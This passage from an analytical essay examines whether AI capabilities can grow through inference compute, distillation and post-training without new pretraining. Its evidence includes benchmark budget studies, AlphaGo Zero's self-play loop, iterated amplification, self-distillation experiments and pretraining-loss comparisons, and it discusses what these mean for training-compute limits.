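The models seldom used up their tokens. Without feedback, between 92 and 100 per cent of attempts on every set except TerminalBench ended because the model was repeating itself. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the models got nine-tenths of their gain from resubmission within three or four answers. Extra hardware would not have helped these attempts, because the model had stopped producing new ideas with most of its tokens unused.

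A better program might get more out of the same weights. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and describe their results as a lower bound. They did not try programs that branch at promising points or use a checker to steer the search. But writing such a program takes engineering work, so any gains would not quite come from compute alone either.

### What newer models did with the same budgets

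The comparison between generations bears most directly on retraining, since old and new models had the same budgets and tools. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate attempts, so a single lucky success didn't count. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six task sets (the five above and the hacking puzzles). The increase was largest on FrontierMath and the hacking puzzles. On those two sets and TerminalBench, the newly solved tasks were mostly the harder ones.

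Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every set except HealthBench. They used fewer tokens to do it on four of the six sets, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, whereas later models generally kept improving at larger inference budgets. Newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in budget on TerminalBench and the hacking puzzles. Training therefore raised both the models' starting scores and the amount of inference they could use productively, which makes training and inference complements as much as substitutes.

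This is good evidence that some abilities did need new weights, at least with the amount of computation anyone is likely to use. Five or ten failures at 10 million tokens each can't rule out that an older model would succeed at 10 billion, though there is little reason to expect this once a model has begun to repeat itself.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

An owner with a fixed number of tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them among several independent ones. McFadyen and colleagues used the same records to compare one attempt using all the tokens with ten attempts using a tenth each, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. For HealthBench, success meant scoring above the median.

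| Task set | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

Splitting the budget across several attempts helped a lot on questions that need no tools, even when the budget was small. On mathematics and software tasks, each attempt needed a long run before it made progress, so splitting helped only slightly, and only near the largest budgets tested.

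The HealthBench figure is probably too high, because the method takes the best of ten attempts, which tends to pick the ones that the automatic judge scored too generously. The judge's scores often differed widely from those of two stronger judges, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 on scores that mostly lie between 0 and 1. McFadyen and colleagues reply that the errors go both ways and so cancel out, but this would be true of an average, not of the best of ten. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, because its judge almost never accepted a wrong answer.

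Splitting helped newer models less than older ones on all five sets. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Extra chips can run more attempts at once but do much less to speed up a single chain. This matters for the overhang argument because the newest models have been gaining more from long chains and less from parallel attempts.

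### The price of saving a factor of ten in training

McFadyen and colleagues did not compare models by training compute, so their results don't show how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates this from published benchmark results. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Such a ban would be much weaker if the owner of a smaller model could match a larger one by using more compute at inference.

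Ruiloba Portilla averaged the scores of the ten best models in each range of token use. For models released in every half-year examined, the averages rose with more tokens and then levelled off or fell. Models with more training scored higher at every token budget. On most benchmarks, scores peaked at higher token counts over time, but the gain per extra token showed no consistent trend.

The trade-off between training and inference compute comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. The post estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or 25 times as much. Its own token counts give a lower figure of 14.4 times, or just under 1.2 orders of magnitude. To reach a score of 70 per cent, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models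 trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300.

Ruiloba Portilla describes the estimate as in line with Villalobos and Atkinson's one to two orders of magnitude, but the estimate counts tokens, while theirs measured computation. If developers increase weights and training text together, a model trained with a tenth of the computation has about a third as many weights, so each token takes about a third as much computation. Fourteen times as many tokens would then need only about 4.5 times as many FLOP. That is less than the range Villalobos and Atkinson gave in 2023, though the models' actual sizes could change the figure considerably.

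For someone who already owns a model and some chips, tokens are the more useful measure. If the old example model needs 14.4 times as many tokens to make up for each factor of ten in training, it would need about 200 times as many to do as well as a successor with a hundred times as much training. The machines freed when training ends could run at most 70,000 copies of the old model, which would do the work of about 340 copies of the successor. If the tokens had to be generated one after another, a job that took the successor an hour would take the old model more than eight days.

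Even that assumes the rate holds over two factors of ten, and the plateaus suggest it would not on many tasks. Over three factors of ten, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, the old model would need 3,000 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the plateaus make a jump that large unlikely, but still recommends that limits on training allow for some gain from inference.

The method is rough because it compares different models that happened to use different numbers of tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues followed the same model as its budget grew. A weak model that writes at great length can lower the average even if long thinking is useful. Scores on any exam also plateau once the best models get nearly everything right.

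A cleaner comparison in the same post uses gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model had nine times as much training, and users can set either to low, medium or high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score also rose about five times as much per extra token as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more per extra token. In general, the larger model's advantage per token was greatest on the harder tests.

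*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified mathematical model where a scoring program picks the best of many answers. In this model, extra inference helps more than extra training if the scores are good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Together with the FrontierMath results, this suggests that longer thinking replaces training least well on hard problems, which are the problems an AI would have to solve to improve AI research.

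### Higher cost per task and larger tasks

The computation that models use on each task has risen enormously since the first reasoning models. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord attributes most recent progress to this increase. If that is right, cost may soon limit progress, because a developer can spread the cost of a training run over billions of answers but has to pay for long thinking every time.

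Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replies in its essay *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a higher cost per task may only mean that the tasks have got bigger. Suppose an older model does a one-hour job for $5, where a person would charge $50, and a newer model does a ten-hour job for $50, where a person would charge $500. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs a tenth as much as the person. Developers could repeat this increase in task size many times without making the AI uneconomic.

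If running the newer model instead cost $50 for a one-hour job that the older one couldn't do, its whole cost advantage would be gone. Redwood Research wants to reserve the term "inference scaling" for this second case, where the AI's cost rises as a share of what a person would cost.

According to the essay, each model should behave somewhat like a human worker up to a point, in that doubling the spending allows a task twice as long. Past that point the returns get worse. Where answers are easy to check, for instance, doubling the task length might take eight times the spending. A better model costs a little less at every task length and stays efficient up to longer tasks.

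Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more computation relative to human cost. The essay's charts use made-up data, so they illustrate the distinction but are not evidence for either view. One reader suggested checking whether inference costs have doubled faster than the length of tasks that AI can complete.

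The AISI results partly support Redwood Research. Newer models could do more than older ones with the same number of tokens, and often needed fewer tokens for the same task, so larger token budgets can't explain all of the improvement. But the same number of tokens can cost different amounts on different models, and McFadyen and colleagues did not compare the models' costs with those of human workers.

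### How fast the price of a given performance falls

A score that is expensive to reach soon becomes cheaper to reach. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47 per cent per quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

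In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for about 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, they fall at about 5-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

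If the cost of a given result falls 13-fold a year, a result that takes 200 times the usual spending today would take only the usual spending in about two years. Longer thinking can therefore give an AI system's owner early use of abilities that later become cheap. That lead could matter a great deal if the owner used it to speed up AI research.

Other estimates of the fall in cost vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks, fell by a median of 73-fold a year. Weighting the estimates by their precision gave 32,000-fold, and leaving out one outlying group brought that down to 27-fold. Benchmark prices may also overstate how fast AI work is getting cheaper. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that finished work in a business includes retries, checking and a person's approval, which probably get cheaper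 much more slowly.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied the listed prices of more than 3,000 models and found a much slower fall. Adjusted for quality, the price per token roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use per task faster than token prices fell. Roodman and Bye followed only the cheapest model that could reach each score, which helps explain why their figure is much larger.

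Zhu also tracked the price of each model from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, and found that prices fell only about 10 per cent a year. Listed prices are an imperfect guide to costs, and someone running an old model on their own machines could still benefit from better chips and more efficient software. But most of the fall in price came from buyers being able to switch to a model with different weights.

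## Distillation: training a model on the results of costlier computation

Longer thinking requires extra computation on every task. Developers can use distillation to avoid repeating that computation by having the model work through problems slowly, then training it to give the results directly. If this works well, they can use extra hardware to make a lasting improvement to the weights without a new pretraining run.

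Distillation takes little computation compared with pretraining. Suppose the 100-billion-weight example model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning on each of a million problems. This takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP, one three-thousandth of the computation used to pretrain it. Training it on a million answers of 100 tokens each takes another 6 × 10^19 FLOP. At full efficiency, the machines that trained the model could do both steps in under an hour. It is harder to determine how much of the benefit of slow reasoning carries over to the quick answers, and how many times developers can repeat the process.

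### Teachers, students and soft targets

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form. A smaller network, the student, learns from a teacher, which is either a large network or a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. Ordinary training gives the student only the right answer to each example, while distillation also gives it the probability the teacher assigns to each wrong answer. For a picture of a BMW, a good network assigns a very low probability to "garbage truck" and a far lower one to "carrot", and that difference contains information about what cars look like.

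A network first gives each possible answer i a score z_i, then converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. In the resulting "soft targets", the probabilities of unlikely answers are large enough to affect training. The table gives made-up scores for a photograph of a car.

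| | Car | Truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's scores | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 1 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 4 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| Student's scores | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Student's probabilities at T = 4 | 45.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% |

The student's loss is −Σ p_i ln q_i, where p_i is the teacher's probability for answer i and q_i is the student's, both at T = 4. Here the loss is 0.98, and it would fall to 0.91 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training changes each of the student's scores in proportion to p_i − q_i, so it raises "car", and it lowers "carrot" about three times as strongly as it lowers "truck". If the student learned only from the correct label, training would lower "truck" and "carrot" equally, because the label gives both a probability of zero.

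Where the correct label is available, Hinton and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of loss:

loss = (1 − w) × T² × (−Σ p_i ln q_i) + w × (−ln q_correct)

The second part uses a temperature of 1 and works best with a fairly small weight w. A high temperature shrinks the adjustments from the first part, and the factor T² compensates for this.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was trained on the large one's soft targets. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set after they raised its score for that digit by a fixed amount.

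Their speech-recognition experiment is more relevant to the question of hardware, because the student was the same size as each of the teacher networks. One network classified 58.9 per cent of short stretches of sound correctly, and the average of ten such networks reached 61.1 per cent. A single network distilled from the ten reached 60.8 per cent. It kept most of the gain from using ten times the computation, but took no more computation to run than the original network.

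Language models can use the same loss for every next token. A simpler method is to have the teacher write out its reasoning and fine-tune the student to predict that text, which doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities. However, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) found in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* that fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning produced significantly weaker students when that reasoning ended in wrong answers. A student that learns to write long reasoning also has to write it for each task. To save computation at inference, it has to learn to reach the same answers with shorter reasoning.

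### What it costs to copy a stronger model

The cost of distillation follows from the usual rules of thumb. If the student has N_S weights and learns from D_S tokens, and the teacher has N_T weights and learned from D_T tokens, the total is about

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The first term is for training the student, the second is for running the teacher on the same text, and the third is for training the teacher, which requires no extra computation if the teacher already exists. If the example model taught a student with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, training the student would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP and running the teacher would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is about 4 per cent of the computation used to train the teacher.

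This formula simplifies one from *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mostly at Apple, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and measured how well they predicted ordinary English text. When a teacher already existed, distillation produced better students than ordinary training up to a certain amount of computation, which was higher for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training did at least as well. If the developer also had to train the teacher and wanted only one student from it, ordinary training was always better.

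A stronger teacher didn't always produce a better student either. As teachers improved, students improved at first and then got worse, because they could no longer imitate the teacher well. Busbridge and colleagues call this the "capacity gap". It limits how much of a very capable system's ability developers can transfer to a small one. The researchers measured only prediction error, though, so their results may not carry over to distilled reasoning.

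Distillation from a stronger model therefore spreads an ability that somebody has already paid to develop. It lets developers who are behind catch up cheaply, and it is probably one reason the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls so fast. But the developer of the best model has no better one to copy, so it needs a different teacher to advance beyond the highest level reached so far. The obvious candidate is its own model run with more computation.

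### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

DeepMind showed in 2017 how far this can go in the game of Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random play and used no human games. Its single network takes in a board position and gives p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

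1. In each position, the same kind of search that Jones used in Hex explores possible continuations 1,600 times. How often it explored each move gives a new set of move probabilities, π, which are usually much better than p.
2. The program plays whole games against itself, choosing its moves according to π. The rules of Go determine the winner, z.
3. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v towards z.
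4. The improved network guides the next searches, which makes them stronger too.

Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the loss is

(z − v)² − Σ π_i ln p_i

The first part trains the network to predict the result of a game from a position. The second part is the distillation loss from the photograph example, with the search as the teacher.

Each round brought only a small improvement, as Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain, but there were a great many rounds. After 36 hours the program was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after several months of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. These are the ratings with five seconds of thinking per move, except for the last row, which involves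 no search:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The network learned to play at roughly a professional's level without looking ahead. But it was still 2,130 Elo points weaker than the same network with search, so it should win only about one game in 200,000 against it. Distillation made search much more effective without replacing it. According to Ord, training levelled off when the network could no longer get better at predicting the search's choices. Search still improved play enormously then, so the limit was how much the network could learn from the results. A loop like this may need a larger network to continue, which would mean training a new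 one.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same method for Hex. They first trained a network to imitate a plain search program that simulated 10,000 games before each move. The network did no search of its own but played about as well as the program, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When they used the network to guide the search, the guided search beat the plain program in 97 per cent of games. With twice as many simulations, the plain program won only 56 per cent of games against the original. The network therefore improved play far more than doubling the hardware would have, even though it halved the speed of the search.

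In each round, the network can only become as good as the search it learns from. The new network then improves the search, which raises this limit for the next round, and later networks comfortably beat the searches from earlier rounds. Anthony and colleagues note that most of the running time goes into searching, which separate machines can do with very little communication. Extra chips, even poorly connected ones, can therefore speed up this kind of learning almost directly.

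### Tasks that have no winner

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more general version, now known as iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means calling a model many times to get a better result than it gives in one attempt. AlphaGo Zero does this through search. Christiano (2017) suggests in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that, outside games, it could mean breaking a question into parts or thinking about it for longer.

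*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of distillation directed by a person. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. In the next round the copies are more capable, so they can handle harder parts. If each question has five parts, a model trained for six rounds would ideally match an organisation with 5^6, or about 15,600, people at its lowest level. The purpose was safety as much as ability. The method was meant to train AI on tasks too complicated for a person to judge, without giving it a crude numerical goal.

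The researchers tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the right answers, but used about twice the computation per question. However, a program the researchers had written split up the questions, because these problems break down in a known way. They acknowledge that the results are not evidence about whether people could split up real tasks.

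One commenter on Christiano's article thought the comparison with Go left out an important difference. A game of Go always ends with a winner, which keeps the network's judgements from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" in this sense and more likely to be stable.

### Ord's argument about language models

Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025) that AI companies might run the same loop with language models. A developer would start with a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and amplify it by having it write out a great deal of reasoning. The developer would then train a new model to produce the final answers without that reasoning, amplify the new model, and repeat the process. Each round might take much less time than a major pretraining run. Ord considers this a plausible route to very rapid improvement,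 and arguably a form of recursive self-improvement.

He also describes a more modest use of the same hardware, in which slow reasoning produces or selects better text for pretraining the next base model. That could help a developer who is short of good data, but it would still require retraining.

Ord cautions that the comparison with Go may not hold, because the loop might level off quickly, need many more weights with each round, take too long per step, or require years of engineering. Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the loop in data on published models. For a given amount of training computation, developers are choosing smaller models and training them on more text. Relative to the size that would make the best use of that computation, model size has halved about every 15 months. Smaller models need less computation to generate reasoning for training, so Ruiloba Portilla concludes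 that the preconditions for the loop are in place, though the data can't show whether anyone is running it. The trend is weak evidence for the loop, since any company with many customers also wants models that are cheap to run.

### Where the improvement has to come from

A model gains nothing on average from training on unselected samples of its own output. Suppose it gives one answer a probability of 79 per cent. It produces that answer 79 per cent of the time, and training then raises the answer's score in proportion to the remaining 21 points. The other 21 per cent of the time, it produces a different answer, and training lowers the first answer's score in proportion to 79 points. On average, the two effects cancel exactly. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) confirmed that a model's overall certainty stayed flat through five rounds of such training when each round used each sample only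 once.

For the model to improve, the training examples must be better than its ordinary output. Developers can ensure this by using a program to check the model's answers and keeping only the correct ones. This works even if the model solves a problem in only 1 per cent of attempts, but it produces no examples if the model never solves the problem.

Where no program can check the answers, developers can train the model on the most common answer from many attempts. As with voting at inference, this helps only when the most common answer is right. Otherwise, training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. Selecting training examples by the model's own confidence has a similar weakness. In a single trial, *Temperature, Not Knowledge* found that this selection made the model's overconfidence worse.

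A model could also check its own reasoning, but small ones do this badly. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested whether three sizes of the language model Qwen3 could spot an error in mathematical reasoning. Even with a correct worked solution to compare against, the models spotted it in only 13 to 25.5 per cent of cases. A model that can solve a problem with help may still be a poor judge of someone else's attempt. Some failures were replies that the researchers' software couldn't read, and larger models may do much better.

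### Experiments with models that teach themselves

Several recent experiments use a method described in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), in which one model is both teacher and student. The student sees a problem and writes an answer. The teacher has the same weights but also sees a worked solution, and it only computes its probabilities for each next token in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

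Seeing the solution gives the teacher a large advantage. Qiu and Agarwal found that on problems the models had failed in all 12 attempts, seeing the solution raised success in new attempts from at most 3 per cent to between 41 and 64 per cent. The students gained very little of this advantage. Qwen3 can work with or without a separate thinking stage, and when teacher, student and final test all used the same mode, training brought no lasting gain.

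The two larger models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, did gain a lot when the teacher was in thinking mode and the student was not, but showing the teacher the solution did not cause the gain. In tests without the thinking stage, students whose teachers had seen only the problem scored higher than students whose teachers had also seen the solution, by 15 percentage points at 4 billion weights and 9 points at 8 billion. The models were learning to do without the thinking stage what they could already do with it.

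This is the distillation half of Ord's loop, and it took remarkably little compute. Training used 3,200 problems with answers of up to 1,024 tokens, or at most 3.3 million tokens in total. Writing the answers, running the teacher over them and training the student takes about 10N FLOP per token. The total for the largest model is less than 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 11 minutes on one H100 chip. But the quick mode can still write out its steps in the answer, so the students may have improved partly by writing more.

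Ord's loop also needs the slow mode to improve, or the model will have nothing new to learn in a second round. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) offers some evidence that it can improve. After similar training, the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 also did better with thinking turned on, including on outside tests. But when the researchers trained on long thinking instead of short answers, the gains turned into losses. They suggest that the method improves a model's access to reasoning abilities it already has. Qiu and Agarwal likewise found that repeated training made a model succeed more often on problems within its reach but did not bring new problems within reach.

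Radevski and colleagues found further evidence that students learn little from the solutions themselves. In self-distillation, unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, the correctness of the solution shown to the teacher made little difference. Correct and incorrect solutions changed the student in nearly the same way except at the final answer, which is a small part of the loss.

### Do errors build up over many rounds?

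A model trained on its own output may learn from the mistakes in it and make more of them in the next round. In the worst outcome, which researchers call model collapse, the model's output becomes less varied, rare content disappears and performance eventually falls. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) points out that repeated self-training also has a long record of success, and that developers can limit the damage by mixing real data into each round. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* reports that self-training changes a model's confidence much more than its knowledge, so developers can undo most of the change without using any correct answers.

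How developers filter a model's output seems to matter more than the number of rounds of training. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-weight models on their own output for ten generations in English, German and Turkish. They measured compositionality, the degree to which the meaning of a phrase follows from its parts. Without filtering, compositionality rose and then fell. The improvement lasted when they kept only output that passed a task-based check, but not when they discarded output at random.

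Careful selection can prevent collapse without making progress accelerate. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) took a 3-billion-weight Llama model through nine generations of self-training. Its scores rose on every benchmark in every generation, but by less and less. None of these language experiments reproduced AlphaGo Zero's sustained improvement. However, they used small models, and leading developers already rely on a training loop much like AlphaGo Zero's for reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks.

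## How far a base model can be improved without new pretraining

Besides training a model on its own best work, developers can give it tools, write better prompts, build programs that organise its work, or fine-tune it on selected examples. These methods help with different tasks, so their gains are hard to compare. One way to compare them is to estimate how much extra pretraining would have produced the same gain.

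### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this measure the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose developers train a model with computation C, then add an improvement that raises its score on some test. If they would have needed computation C′ to reach the same score through training alone, the gain is

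C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the improved model does as well on that test as an unimproved model with five times as much training. It may do no better on anything else, whereas extra pretraining usually helps with many kinds of task.

Davidson and colleagues used scores from other researchers' papers instead of running their own experiments, and these scores usually gave only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-weight model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3, which had no tools, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. This estimate may be slightly too high, because GPT-3 was trained on very little text for its size by later standards, and a better-planned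 run could probably have matched it with less computation.

The table gives some of their other estimates. The one-time cost is the computation for fine-tuning, as a share of the computation used to train the original model.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on three kinds of test | 0.1% | unchanged |
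| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | over 13 on factual questions | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Showing a few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
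| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for pretraining. For the 100-billion-weight example model, 1 per cent is 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If that fine-tuning improved the model as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining computation, the same result through pretraining would have taken an extra 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 400 times as much as the fine-tuning.

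The very large gain for InstructGPT needs some care. If a test score rises by b points with every tenfold increase in training, and an improvement adds g points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/b)

An improvement worth 10 points has a gain of 10 if b is 10, but a gain of 10,000 if b is 2.5. A huge gain can therefore mean that pretraining is a poor way to teach the skill. For example, a base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. A larger base model does much the same, but a little fine-tuning teaches the model to answer.

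An owner who has more chips but doesn't want to train anything can get only some of these gains. Solved examples, step-by-step reasoning and voting among many answers leave the weights unchanged and use more computation per answer. When researchers added voting to the model that had learned from cleaned scientific text, the lower bound on its gain in mathematics rose from 67 to 2,000, but this required at least 64 times as much inference. Most of the other rows required training, but very little.

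The gains can't be multiplied together, because they were measured on different tests and some of the techniques fix the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues left open how large the combined gain could be and whether the gains would grow or shrink as models got larger. Their figures are also out of date. Developers have since built tool use, instruction-following and step-by-step reasoning into ordinary products, so those gains can't be added again to a current model.

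The setup around a model can still matter a great deal. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted for OpenAI's models. This difference shows the effect of the setup rather than computation alone, since somebody had to design the adaptation and buying more chips doesn't supply a better design. To convert the difference into a compute-equivalent gain, we would need to know how scores on this test rise with training alone, and a perfect score hides any further improvement.

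### What pretraining loss and the capability index measure

A better test of how much post-training can add is to compare models that were equally good at predicting text before post-training. Outsiders could rarely do this until late 2026, when Pachocki released the necessary figures for OpenAI on 22 November and Kaplan released Anthropic's on 4 December.

Both companies published pretraining loss, the prediction error used in the scaling laws, averaged over the tokens of a text the model has not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. For instance, a loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Developers measure the loss on the base model, so RL does not affect it.

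OpenAI measured its models' loss, or prediction error, on code from its own software that it had held back from training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which tests AI models, count 13 such models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Anthropic used different text and units, so a lower loss for Claude doesn't mean it predicts text better. Even on the same text, the two companies' figures could differ because their models split words into tokens differently. If a model's total loss on a passage is 90, its loss per token is 0.9 when the passage has 100 tokens and 0.6 when it has 150. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which makes their loss per token look lower.

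To measure what the models can do after all their training, Kaplan uses Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes as putting models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its standard form, the theory predicts a score from the gap between ability and difficulty:

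expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer chooses the values that best fit all the known scores at once. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, and a new benchmark can replace one on which every model now does well. The numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

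### Equal loss and rising scores

The values below are from Kaplan's charts, as given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
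| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 predicted text almost exactly as well as GPT-4o before post-training, but ended up 15.5 and 22 points ahead of it on the index. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than any of them but gained only 10 points. Among the Claude models, the loss stayed the same while the index rose by 10.5 points.

Epoch AI estimates that models without a reasoning stage improved by about 6 points a year, so a rise of 22 points would have taken them nearly four years. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. On Epoch AI's public index, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1. These scores are close to Anthropic's figures, although the two versions of the index use partly different tests.

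GPT-4.5 also allows a very rough estimate of a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose its better pretraining was worth a tenfold increase in computation and accounts for its entire 10-point gain. At that rate, o3's 22-point gain would be worth about 160 times as much pretraining computation (10^2.2). But the tenfold figure is an assumption, and GPT-4.5 also had its own post-training.

Equal loss doesn't prove that two models have the same base. Different networks can reach the same loss, which also depends partly on how developers adjust the size of the weight updates near the end of training. Comparing models by loss is still much better than comparing them by release date, because it largely rules out the possibility that the later models were just better predictors.

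The higher scores combine the effect of RL with the effect of longer thinking, which can be considerable even when the weights are fixed. o1 and o3 use far more tokens per answer than GPT-4o, and most of the Claude models' gain came with 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Epoch AI likewise found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump on several measures, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models.

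### Whether post-training was enough on its own

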